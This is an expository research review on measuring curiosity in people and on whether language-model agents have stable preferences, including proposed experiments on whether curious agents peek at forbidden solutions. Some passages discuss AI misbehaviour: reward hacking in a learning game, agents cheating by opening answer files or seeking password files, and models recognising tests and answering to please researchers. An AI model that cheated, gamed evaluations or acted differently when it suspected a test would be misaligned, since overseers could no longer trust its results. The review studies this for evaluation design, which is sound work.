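Another common method uses trivia questions, usually measuring curiosity by how long people will wait to get the answer. But asking for an answer quickly can also be a sign of low curiosity. In an experiment from *Curiosity and the desire for agency*, 24 students at Columbia University could ask for the answer whenever they liked. On questions whose answers they didn't already know, the students waited longer before asking when they were curious, apparently because they wanted to try to work out the answer themselves.

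### Several motives in one price

The price someone pays for early news does not show how curious they are, because dread of the news can lower what they will pay. Someone who pays 3 cents might have 3 cents' worth of curiosity and no dread, or 5 cents' worth of curiosity and 2 cents' worth of dread.

Golman and colleagues' last experiment shows that dread can affect whether people seek information. Before deciding whether to do the dull task, each participant saw two possible scores, one of which was theirs. When both scores were above average, 60% of people completed the task to find out which was correct. When both were below average, only 39% did, although the number of possible scores was the same.

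Liew, Embrey and Newell (2023), in *The non-unitary nature of information preference*, found a similar pattern when the information was free. Their 279 participants played lotteries for points and could choose "Find Out Now" or "Keep It Secret" before a 20-second wait. The researchers varied the chance of winning from 1% to 99% and adjusted the prize to keep the expected payoff the same. Participants generally became keener to find out as a win became more likely. When the lottery could only lose them points, they generally became less keen as a loss became more likely. If they had only wanted to remove uncertainty, they would have been keenest at 50%, where uncertainty is greatest.

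A lottery task with two prizes can separate these motives. The participant receives both prizes but can learn the value of only one early. Someone who wants to reduce their uncertainty about the total should ask about the prize with the wider range of possible values. Many people do favour that prize, but most also favour the one with the higher average value, as if they wanted something pleasant to look forward to. People differ widely in how they weigh the range against the average.

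In *Individual differences in information-seeking*, Kelly and Sharot (2021) measured people's motives by asking about them. Across five studies with 543 people, they offered participants 40 pieces of information, such as how friends and family would rate their intelligence. Participants rated how much they wanted each one, how useful it would be, how they would feel if they knew it or never knew it, and how often they thought about the subject. Usefulness, feelings and frequency of thought each helped predict what people wanted to know, but their relative importance varied by topic. Usefulness was the main motive for at most about a quarter of people when the information was about their own traits, for 43% when it was about finance and for 58% when it was about health.

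Kelly and Sharot repeated the traits study three weeks later with a new list of traits. They measured how well each person's weights agreed across the two occasions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.30 for usefulness, 0.54 for feelings and 0.56 for frequency of thought. In finance, it was about 0.3 for usefulness and feelings, and almost zero for frequency of thought. People's reasons for wanting information are somewhat stable, but less so for some topics than others.

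Experimenters can avoid part of this problem by choosing information that is neither good nor bad news, as Golman and colleagues did with the puzzles. An AI agent's own test result would be a poor choice because it could be good or bad news for the agent.

### A questionnaire checked against real choices

Questionnaires are cheaper than lotteries, but people may not do what they say they would. In *Measuring Information Preferences*, Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2019) therefore built a questionnaire and tested it against real decisions.

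The Information Preferences Scale has 13 items: five about personal characteristics, three about health, three about finance and two general ones. Most describe a specific situation. In one, a doctor could estimate how long you will live. In another, you put your retirement savings into one fund ten years ago and could now find out how much you would have had in the alternative. The answers run from 1 ("Definitely don't want to know") to 4 ("Definitely want to know"). In the first study, with 380 people, 32% of all answers favored not knowing, compared with 51% for the retirement question.

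The information in these situations might be upsetting but could improve later decisions. Unlike the lottery tasks, the questionnaire therefore measures something closer to a willingness to face useful facts than to pure curiosity. Its scores correlated at only 0.22 with those on a standard curiosity questionnaire.

Ho and colleagues tested the questionnaire's reliability in two ways. They measured whether answers to different items go together using Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when they do. It was 0.86 in the first study and slightly above 0.8 in the second, but only 0.52 to 0.61 for the three finance items alone. They also tested whether people give similar answers later. In the second study, 500 people filled in the questionnaire twice, four weeks apart. Their total scores had a correlation of 0.64, which means that the first set of scores accounts for about 41% of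 the variation in the second. By topic, the correlations were 0.67 for health, 0.63 for personal characteristics, 0.58 for the general items and 0.56 for finance. People who want to know more than most will probably still do so a month later, but their scores may change considerably.

The third study tested whether the scores predicted behaviour. In two surveys two weeks apart, 1,430 people could choose to visit a website with information they might not enjoy, such as their risk of burnout or the effects of climate change where they lived. They filled in the questionnaire in only one of the surveys. The two-week gap made people less likely to choose a link just to be consistent with their earlier answers.

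Each extra point on the four-point scale multiplied the odds of choosing the link by 1.83. The figure was 1.84 when people made the decision two weeks after the questionnaire and 2.04 when they made it two weeks before. The effect is modest. One point is about two standard deviations, so if a person with an average score had a 50% chance of choosing the link, someone one standard deviation higher would have about a 57% chance.

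The questionnaire also predicted decisions about subjects it did not mention. Each additional point multiplied the odds of choosing to get information by 2.56 for the gender pay gap in the person's occupation, and by 1.69 for the effects of climate change. Another questionnaire used general statements such as "I would rather not know how others perceive me". Its scores did not predict people's decisions, although they had a correlation of −0.54 with Ho and colleagues' scores (negative because it measures avoidance).

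The questionnaire predicted a real decision in every domain it covers except finance, where it did not predict who would look at a retirement calculator. The paper's abstract gives the impression that it succeeded in all of them, including finance. The finance items did predict who would look up the pay gap. The finance part may just be a poor measure, because it has only three items and they are loosely related to one another.

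In the version published in 2021, which reports on over 2,300 people, Ho and colleagues conclude that information preferences are a stable trait but can differ between domains. A person's answers about health tend to be correlated with each other, as do their answers about money and about personal characteristics. Answers are also correlated across these domains, but more weakly, so someone may want every medical result and still not want to know what their colleagues think of them. These figures are a useful benchmark for claims about language models because they show how much stability and predictive power researchers accept as evidence of a trait in people.

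### When the measures disagree

If all these methods measured one trait, people who scored high on one would score high on the others. Liew and colleagues tested this by giving their participants Ho and colleagues' questionnaire and others on curiosity, personality and discomfort with uncertainty. The scores were almost unrelated to how often people chose to find out early. The choices themselves were consistent, as people who wanted early news of gains also tended to want early news of losses, with a correlation of 0.73. Liew and colleagues conclude that "information preference" is not a single thing. The mismatch with Ho and colleagues' questionnaire is perhaps unsurprising, since most of its items concern useful information and the lottery news was useless. The curiosity questionnaire's failure to predict the choices is harder to explain.

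Jach, Cools and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in information demand have a low dimensional structure*, compared 820 people's scores on 15 personality measures with their behavior on nine tasks. The tasks had a common element, which separated people who explore to resolve uncertainty from people who explore more randomly. Personality scores predicted where someone fell between the two. The best predictors included thrill seeking, stress tolerance and extraversion, rather than the traits most central to curiosity, such as openness to experience.

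A measure of curiosity can be internally consistent and still correlate only weakly with other measures. This is a reason to test AI agents on several tasks, and to be wary of treating a model's answers to a curiosity questionnaire as a substitute for observing its choices.

### Does curiosity predict cheating?

There is little evidence on how curiosity affects people's willingness to look at information they have been told not to see. Researchers who study peeking have mostly measured self-control or honesty instead of curiosity. In the experiments that measured how much people would pay to satisfy their curiosity, participants were not forbidden to look.

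Psychologists often study peeking by telling a child not to look at a hidden toy and then leaving the room. Białecka-Pikul, Białek and colleagues (2022), in *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds*, used a modified version with 252 children and found that 35% peeked. Children with low inhibitory control (a weak ability to hold back impulses) at age 2 were about six times as likely to peek at two and a half. Self-control therefore has a large effect on peeking, and two children who are equally curious about the toy could behave differently because only one can resist looking.

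The setting may also affect how often children peek at answers. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* reports that 40% of primary-school children peeked at the correct answers at least once, compared with over 60% in earlier research. The rate may have been lower because the task took place at school and resembled a test, which may have made peeking seem more clearly wrong.

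Other researchers treat peeking as a sign of curiosity. *Epistemic Curiosity in Kea Parrots and Human Children* (2025) compared three-year-olds with kea, a parrot known for investigating objects. Among the children, 48% peeked at least once, compared with 88% of the kea. The children peeked more after an event that violated their expectations, but the event made no difference to the kea. The children's peeking looks more like a response to a particular question, while the kea seem to have investigated everything. The amount of peeking does not measure willingness to break rules in either species.

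For adults, there is indirect evidence against a strong link between curiosity and cheating. *Who lies?* (2018), a large reanalysis of cheating experiments, found that people who scored higher on honesty-humility, a personality trait that includes sincerity and fairness, cheated less (odds ratio 0.53). Agreeableness was the only other basic trait associated with cheating, so there was no association with openness to experience, the basic trait closest to curiosity. But people in these experiments typically cheat by misreporting a private result, such as a die roll, to earn more money. There is no answer to peek at, so curiosity has little chance to affect whether they cheat.

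Two experiments combine looking for information with cheating. In one, described on the web page *strategic curiosity*, participants had to report their first roll of a die, and some could roll again out of interest. People who saw a higher number on an extra roll were more likely to misreport than people who rolled only once, while those who saw the same number or a lower one were less likely to. What people saw seems to have mattered more than whether they looked. Some people who already meant to lie may also have kept rolling until they saw a number they liked.

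*Peer Behavior Profoundly Influences Dishonesty* reports two studies in which a total of 617 people could look up how others had behaved. People searched much more when looking was free than when it cost something, which made them more likely to see others cheating and then to cheat themselves. The free and costly versions were separate studies, so the price may not explain the whole difference. If it does, lowering the price of information can increase cheating even among people who were not looking for a way to cheat.

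Chen and colleagues came closest to connecting how much people pay to satisfy their curiosity with risky behaviour. Before the lotteries, participants took a quiz judging whether seven emails and websites were real or were phishing attempts, which try to trick people into giving away passwords. Those who later paid more had made more mistakes on the quiz. However, their mistakes tended to be calling real messages fake, so this is not evidence that curiosity makes people easier to trick. The quiz also did not ask anyone to click a link. No published experiment appears to have measured what people would pay to satisfy their curiosity and then left the same people alone with an answer they were forbidden to see.

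## Whether language models have stable preferences

We can infer someone's curiosity from the price they pay for information only if their choices are reasonably consistent. A person who pays 3 cents for early news should also be willing to pay 2 cents, and should make the same choice if the two options swap places on the screen. Language models sometimes fail these simple checks, so before asking what a model would give up for a useless file, we need to know whether its choices reveal any stable preferences. Most of the evidence concerns money, medical decisions and good causes rather than information.

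### Reading preferences from a model's scores

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. In one question, option A had an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of risk) of 10%, while option B had 12% and 20%. The model had to reply with a single letter.

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

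P(i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Here *uᵢ* is the score of token *i*, the sum covers every token in the model's vocabulary, and τ is the "temperature", which controls how random the output is. If A scores 2, B scores 1 and all other tokens have negligible probability, the model picks A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5.

Economists have long used the same formula to describe people's choices. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the shocks follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the softmax formula gives the exact choice probabilities. Economists have to infer people's utilities from many choices. Seven of the twelve models had published weights, so Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly and see how strongly each model favoured an option. For the other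 five, they mostly had to ask each question many times.

Softmax converts any scores into probabilities, even meaningless ones, so the shared formula does not show that models have preferences. The scores behave like utilities only if they are consistent from one question to the next. Buchanan and Foster checked for this consistency with six tests from the theory of rational choice, each scored from 0 to 1.

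| Test | What a consistent model does | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the permitted letters | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Gives two identical portfolios equal probability | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Prefers a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C | 0.857–1.000 |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes the better one | 1.000 for all |
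| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one appears | 0.122–0.920 |

The models almost always ranked portfolios sensibly. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score, contradicting itself in about one chain of comparisons in seven. (The paper's text gives the minimum as 0.957, but its table shows 0.857.) However, these results come after Buchanan and Foster asked each question twice, with the portfolios swapped, and combined the scores to cancel out any preference for a position.

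Without the correction, position strongly affects the models' answers. When the two portfolios were identical, ten of the twelve models gave one letter more than 86% of the probability on average. An appendix shows that position also affected real choices in the seven open-weight models. The main text describes only the bias between identical portfolios, and calls it harmless because it makes no difference which one a model picks. Swapping the order never changed the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. When a higher return came with higher risk, the models chose the same position in both orders in 14% of pairs. This rose to 42% when the two portfolios were about equally attractive. Position therefore has the most influence when the choice depends on preference, as a choice between a useless file and a few points would.

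The independence scores are a bigger problem for measuring how much a model would give up for something, because that amount depends on the strength of its preference. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.503, which corresponds to roughly a threefold change in the odds between two portfolios after a third, clearly worse one was added. A model that favoured A by two to one might then favour it by six to one, which would leave its ranking the same but change the strength of its preference.

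Buchanan and Foster also estimated each model's attitude to risk, using the formula

value = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and a larger β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 to 0.0114. Rewording the question changed some of these estimates considerably. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was the second most risk-averse of the seven open-weight models under the original wording (0.0091), the least under a terser one (0.0002) and the most under a third (0.0058). Suppose it had to choose between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 35%. The first and third estimates imply that it would prefer the safer portfolio, and the second implies the riskier one. Google's Gemma 4 was much steadier, at between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Some models may therefore have stable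 attitudes to risk while others do not.

These are attitudes to risk rather than curiosity, and the models answered in a single token, whereas agents usually reason before they act. When Buchanan and Foster let four small models reason first, the effect of position grew in all four and reversed direction in one.

### Asking models what they want

Asking models about their preferences would be easier, but their answers are often wrong. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave descriptions of patients to three models, including GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. For each patient, the model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate prompt, it estimated how likely the illness was.

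The two answers together show how a model weighs its possible mistakes. If missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring is not an option, a doctor should diagnose the illness whenever its probability is above 20%. Yamin and colleagues calculated how bad each mistake would have to be to best explain each model's decisions. They also asked the models to state how bad each mistake was.

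The implied costs matched 61–82% of decisions, depending on the model, while the stated costs matched 24–60%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the widest gap, at 82% against 24–28%. The comparison favours the implied costs, because the researchers had fitted them to the same decisions. Still, GPT-5's stated costs matched fewer decisions than picking one of the three options at random, which would match about a third. A model's statement about whether it is curious deserves similar caution.

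Even the implied costs were not very stable. When the researchers added each model's own probability estimate to the prompt, the models deferred less often, as if deferring had become more costly. In some settings they had originally deferred almost every time, which can look perfectly consistent without involving much weighing of costs.

A change of scenario can have a larger effect. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models play the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a pot to give another. If the other player refuses, the first keeps everything, so a selfish player gives nothing. Most models gave close to half. The size of the pot made almost no difference, but the model's role often mattered. Llama 4 Scout gave about 45% when it was the player but recommended giving about 1% when it advised the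 player. When Cook and colleagues disguised the game as a currency trade, the model gave nothing.

People might make similar distinctions, since there is less reason to be generous to a bank than to another player. The models could still have preferences despite these changes, but the changes show that a figure from one scenario may be a poor guide to the same model's behavior in another.

### Do these preferences motivate anything?

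A model could choose consistently between outcomes and still do nothing to bring about the ones it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving 1,000 people of a particular nationality. They used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model, and the rankings predicted an average of 94% of a model's choices between new pairs.

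The models then entered an imaginary writing competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. The four tasks were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. A panel of three language models compared pairs of entries without seeing the prizes. Zhou and Ackerman ran the same kind of comparison for several other changes to the prompt.

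| Entry written with | Compared with | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| A prize the model preferred | A prize it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make a maximum effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% |

The first result is statistically indistinguishable from 50%, and preferred prizes did not reliably help in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The effort instruction helped in 25 of them, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement.

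Zhou and Ackerman also checked other possible explanations. Models did not write better when the gap between the two prizes was larger, or when they could reason before writing an essay. They also had room to improve, because the effort instruction produced clearly better essays than the ordinary prompt, while preferred prizes produced no improvement over it. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that choices between outcomes do not reveal desires that motivate behaviour, at least in the models they tested, which did not include the most capable ones available.

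One objection from readers of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same work, was that the models could tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful prizes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did affect quality, and that the models' reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This reply is only partly convincing, because developers train models not to help with things like bioweapons, so a model might hold back even in a story it did not believe. The prompts also told the models to focus solely on the topic, which could have discouraged them from considering the prize.

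Another reader asked how people behave in the same situation. The reply was that human data would be useful but beyond the project's budget, and that the conclusion stands regardless. The comparison seems more important than that, because many people would probably not write a noticeably better essay for their favourite charity than for one they cared less about, and we would not conclude that they have no desires.

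*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result. Five older models rated from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. Coding tasks tended to score high, and tasks such as counting to a billion scored low. In separate sessions, each model had to choose one of two tasks and then carry it out, and the models tended to choose the task they had rated higher. When a model made the same choice twice, the chosen task had scored an average of 12 points higher than the other.

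In response, the post argues that a motivation rating may really be a prediction of performance. A model might give a low rating to counting to a billion because it expects to fail, and avoid the task for the same reason. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the prize.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Nahum and colleagues found that promising a model $1,000 for a task made it more likely to choose that task, but such incentives did not consistently improve its work. Discouraging prompts did make the work worse, much as harmful prizes did in the writing competition. Zhou and Ackerman also cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their performance.

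Preferences may therefore influence which action a model picks more than how well it carries the action out. If so, the writing experiment provides little evidence about peeking, because opening a file is a choice between actions.

### Selling an agent useless information

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) estimated prices from models' choices between hotel rooms on behalf of a user. With data like these, the price of a feature is its effect on the choice divided by the effect of money. If a harbour view adds 0.6 to a room's score and each extra HK$100 subtracts 0.2, the view is worth HK$300.

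The method gave interpretable prices for three large models. Four smaller models had recurring problems, such as picking the first room whatever it offered or apparently preferring to pay more. The large models' prices rose when the user was a business traveller and fell when the user was a student, which is sensible for an assistant but makes it hard to say what the model itself prefers. The room choices, the portfolios and the dictator game were all hypothetical, so neither the user nor the model had real money at stake.

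Researchers can give an agent a real trade-off by offering it the answer after its final submission, as suggested earlier. Suppose a coding agent works through a series of unrelated tasks and, after each submission, can give up some of its points to see a correct solution. Researchers can save the agent's state before it chooses and ask each copy to give up a different number of points, which is impossible with a person. Each copy sees only one offer, so it cannot adjust its answers to look consistent. The scaffold then carries out each copy's choice.

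The random utility model turns these choices into a willingness to pay:

log-odds of buying = κ(w − c)

Here *c* is the price, *w* is the most the agent will typically pay, and κ measures how sharply it responds to price. If the agent buys 80% of the time at 1 point and 20% of the time at 5 points, *w* is 3 points. If it buys 60% of the time at every price, as an agent following a fixed routine might, κ is zero and *w* is not meaningful.

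#### Choosing the currency

Points are the simplest reward to offer an agent, but it may not care about them. Asking it to choose between 3 points and 5 points tests only whether it picks the larger number. A better test is whether it will do extra work to earn points, especially since the models in the writing competition did not work harder for prizes they had said they preferred. Telling the agent how much a point is worth may not be enough to make it act accordingly. When Yamin and colleagues told models what costs to apply, the models often adjusted only partway towards those costs, and sometimes away from them.

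Researchers could make points matter by using them as the reward when training the model on other tasks. They would have to leave the offers of information out of that training, or the model would learn that buying useless information loses points.

Steps are harder for an agent to disregard. Seeing the solution to the first task might use up 5 of the steps available for the second. Researchers could measure how much those steps matter by running the second task with and without them. If the pass rate fell from 60% to 52% without them, an agent that chose to see the solution would give up 8 percentage points of its chance of passing. If the pass rate stayed the same, the agent would in effect give up nothing.

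Tokens are a poor measure of what an agent will give up to see a solution unless the scaffold strictly limits them. The developer pays for them, and the model may not keep track of how many it has used. Reading a longer solution also takes more tokens, so the amount given up would depend on the solution's length. Researchers could instead require the agent to repeat a pointless command, much like the repeated clicks in the experiments on people, but an agent that finishes whatever it starts might keep going even if it had no preference for seeing the solution.

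The solution also has to be useless to the user. A helpful agent would have a good reason to look at it if it could then warn the user about a mistake in its submission. The run should therefore end as soon as the solution appears, and the agent should know this in advance.

#### Checking that the price is stable

Reusens and colleagues tested their hotel prices by rewording the prompt, changing its length, swapping the order of the rooms and using other currencies. A test of curiosity could use similar checks and some suggested by the portfolio experiments.

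| Change to the experiment | Expected result if the agent has a stable preference for information |
|---|---|
| Swap the order of the two options | Same price |
| Reword the offer | Same price |
| Multiply every number of points by ten | Price in points also rises tenfold |
| Add a worse option, such as half the solution at the full price | Same odds between the original two options |
| Use new tasks of similar difficulty and importance | Similar price |
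| Replace the solution with a file the agent knows is blank | Price close to zero |

Offering the agent a blank file as well as the solution distinguishes an interest in information from a tendency to accept offers. If the agent gives up as much for the blank file as for the solution, the experiment has not measured curiosity.

Repeating the same offer or question is a weak test of whether a model's preferences are stable, because it shows only how random the model's answers are. Nahum and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between two sets of a model's motivation ratings, higher than the 0.64 that Ho and colleagues found when people repeated their questionnaire after four weeks. But a month of experience can change a person, whereas the model had the same weights both times. New wordings and new tasks are more informative.

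To find out whether more curious models cheat more, researchers have to rank models by how much they give up for information, and the ranking has to hold when the prompts are reworded. Llama 3.1 8B's attitude to risk would have failed this test, since its rank moved from near the top to the bottom and then to the top.

Testing the method on a model whose preference is already known would also help. Buchanan and Foster did this by training Llama 3.1 8B to have particular attitudes to risk. When they aimed for a β of 0.0045, they measured 0.00456 on portfolios that the model had not seen in training. Researchers could similarly train a model to value a useless solution at 3 points, then check that the experiment measures a value of about 3 points.

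#### When the agent recognises the test

A price list is a standard economics experiment, described in textbooks that models were trained on. In the dictator game, Microsoft's Phi 4 offered 40%, with the justification that offers of around 40–50% are "commonly accepted" in game theory. Cook and colleagues also gave models a standard problem about when to accept a job offer, and many immediately identified it.

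An agent that recognised an experiment on the value of information might reason that the solution cannot change its score and refuse to pay for it. That refusal would reflect the agent's knowledge of economics, and the agent might still open unnecessary files in ordinary work. Another agent might guess that the researchers were studying curiosity and buy the solution because it thought they expected it to.

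One remedy is to make the offer look like part of the job. The agent's instructions could list a command that displays the solutions to completed tasks and mention that each use uses up 5 steps. Cook and colleagues think their currency-trading version worked partly because it directed models away from the academic literature. But a disguise can also change the preference, as it may have done when the other player became a bank. Some researchers instead recommend telling the model what the experiment varies.

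Running both the open and disguised versions would show how much the disguise matters. If the agent gave up a similar amount in both, the result would be less likely to depend on recognising the test. If it gave something up only in the disguised version, researchers could check its reasoning in the open version for references to economics or experiments, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

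## What language models look for when they are free to explore

A simple way to look for curiosity in a language model is to let it choose what to learn about when no answer key is available. Most experiments of this kind require the model to give up little or nothing for information, so they cannot measure how much it would give up. They can still show whether the model repeats its choices, whether it chooses similarly in other tasks, and how much its choices depend on the prompt.

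### Six recipes or one

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a potion-brewing game that psychologists had designed for people. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions, chooses two or four ingredients in order, and finds out whether the recipe was right. An easy potion has 12 possible recipes and a hard one has 24, so a player who never repeated a failed attempt could find all six within the 144 free turns. The player then takes a surprise test on all six recipes and on two new ones that can be worked out from the others.

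The 175 people who played got no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes. Once a player knows one recipe, trying a different potion means giving up a guaranteed success to learn something that earns them nothing. The game therefore comes closer than most to testing whether players will give something up for information, although all they give up is a message that the potion worked.

| Measure | People | Models (50 runs each) |
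|---|---|---|
| Correct in the free turns | 40% | Higher for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B; lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur |
| Correct in the surprise test | 64% | Nearly perfect for Gemini; lower for most others |
| Chose an easy potion | 61% | Similar for Gemini and Centaur; higher for the other three |
| Chose the same potion as last time | 54% | Similar for Gemini; lower for Centaur; higher for the other three |

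Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, did not choose potions as people do either.

GPT-5 and Qwen3 did much worse in the test than in the free turns, apparently because they kept using a recipe that worked. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking. The label is debatable, since the players did not know about the test and were free to repeat a potion. If it does apply, the hacking came from seeking less information than people did, whereas an agent that peeks at an answer is seeking more.

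The patterns were repeatable, as runs of the same model varied less than people did. They mostly held when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words, though Claude learned more in the acrobatic version. Telling models to act like the students in the original experiment changed little. Asking them to reason first made Gemini switch potions more often but left GPT-5's choices largely unchanged.

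However, a repeatable pattern is not necessarily a preference for information. Gemini, Claude and Centaur favoured whichever potion came first in the list, although its position was unrelated to what they could learn from it. Gemini did learn almost every recipe and then cycled through them, much as people did. That could be curiosity, or Gemini could have treated the game as an exercise in which the goal was to learn every recipe.

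### Unfamiliar options and promising ones

Earlier studies of exploration mostly used bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) cites 2024 work by Krishnamurthy and colleagues for the conclusion that models do not explore reliably without substantial help.

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used a richer task, the video game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements in pairs to make new ones. The game has 720 elements, but only about 1.3% of the possible pairs produce anything, so random guessing soon stops working.

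A player might pick an element because it is unfamiliar. Pan and colleagues measure this as

uncertainty = √(log T / (n + 1))

where *T* is the number of turns and *n* is how often the player has used the element. On turn 100, an unused element scores 2.1 and one that the player has used nine times scores 0.7. A player might also pick an element because it could open up many further combinations, a property called empowerment. "Human" leads to 83 new elements, for example, and "alien" to only one. The empowerment of a pair is the probability that it works multiplied by the expected empowerment of whatever it produces.

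In 500 turns, Llama 3.1 8B discovered an average of 9 elements, Llama 3.1 70B discovered 25 and GPT-4o discovered 35. The average among 29,493 human players was 42. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, discovered 177. Pan and colleagues estimated how much uncertainty and empowerment influenced each player's choices. Empowerment had almost no influence on GPT-4o and the Llama models, which mainly favoured unfamiliar elements. Both influenced people's choices, and o1 gave empowerment more weight than people did. Raising the temperature made the weaker models favour unfamiliar elements more strongly but did not make empowerment influence their choices.

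Pan and colleagues also looked inside Llama 3.1 70B for an explanation. The internal feature that best tracked uncertainty was in layer 2, and the one that best tracked empowerment was in layer 72. The features that best predicted the model's choice were in layer 1, so they suggest that the model chooses before it has computed which elements are promising. This evidence is only suggestive, because later layers could still affect a choice that can be predicted from an early one. Switching off the empowerment feature reduced the influence of empowerment. Switching off the uncertainty feature made most of the model's moves invalid, so that feature seems to do more than steer the model toward unfamiliar elements.

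A coding agent that sought novelty would open any file it had not yet opened, whereas one that sought empowerment would prefer files that let it do more, such as a list of commands or passwords. But Little Alchemy 2 is weak evidence of either drive, because the players' task was to discover elements, and a model that was only following instructions would explore too. Guides to the game are also easy to find online, so some of o1's combinations may have come from its training data.

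### Exploring without a task

Agents without a task may still be told to explore. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put agents in three text-based worlds with no goal and told them to explore freely and gather as much useful information as possible in up to 100 steps. They had listed the places, objects and possible actions that a competent explorer should find, and measured the percentage each agent found.

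| Model | Household | Science lab | Crafting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.8 | 89.3 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.3 | 38.7 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 33.7 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 35.5 | 29.3 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on tasks | 32.8 | 12.9 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.3 | 32.1 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on tasks | 11.2 | 15.4 | 11.3 |

The models ranked in nearly the same order in all three worlds, which is the best evidence in these experiments that exploration carries over from one setting to another. But the order is also what one would expect from ability alone. The models also differed in persistence. GPT-4.1 used an average of 25 steps in the household, while Claude used 62.

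Reinforcement learning that rewarded only task success made the two small Qwen models explore less. After this training, Qwen2.5 7B stopped within about 12 steps on average in every world. When the researchers also rewarded exploration, agents sought information more often in ordinary tasks. In failed attempts, 7.5% of these agents' actions were information-seeking, compared with 1.0% for agents trained on task success alone.

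Agents may not explore their surroundings at all unless prompted to. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let an agent built on Qwen3 4B set its own tasks in a folder that contained its source code. It did not list or read the files unless the system prompt encouraged it to. When encouraged, it often got stuck rereading the same files. Left to itself, it wrote calculators, password generators and several programs to check for perfect squares. This agent clearly fails the test of independence from instructions, though the model is very small and the observations are informal.

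Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested six larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The prompt told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. It could store notes and send messages to a human operator, and it ran for ten cycles, with its final response in each cycle becoming its starting point for the next. Szeider ran each model three times and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

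- In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. One o3 agent read up on ant colonies from memory, invented a new search algorithm based on them, wrote code for it and looked for bugs.
- In four runs, the agent ran experiments on itself. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent predicted what it would do first in the next cycle and got it wrong.
- In seven runs, the agent philosophised about its own nature.

GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, and Opus 4.1 philosophised every time. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini divided their runs between self-experiments and philosophy, and Grok 4 did each of the three once. If all six models had picked patterns at random at the overall rates, the chance of three or more each sticking to a single pattern would be only about 3%, so the differences between models are probably real. However, where Szeider set the temperature, it was 0.2 or lower, which tends to make repeated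 runs alike.

The agents also had little to investigate, since they had no files to open and no web access. They may have spent the time on philosophy because they lacked interest in the outside world or because they lacked access to it. The prompt also encouraged exploration by describing the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and telling it to choose what to explore. The runs show that some models have stable habits when they have nothing to do, but not that any of them would go looking for information.

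### Scoring what is worth knowing

What an agent looks for also depends on what it is trying to find out and what it already knows. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, build both into a measure of how much a model favours a piece of information:

score(h | o, H) = P("Yes" | h, o, H)

Here *h* is the piece of information, *o* is the objective and *H* is the history of what the model has asked about and learned. In the prompt, the researchers ask whether *h* is worth pursuing for that objective and allow the answers "Yes", "No" and "Uncertain". They read the probability of "Yes" directly from the model, without waiting for it to answer. Buchanan and Foster did the same with choices between portfolios.

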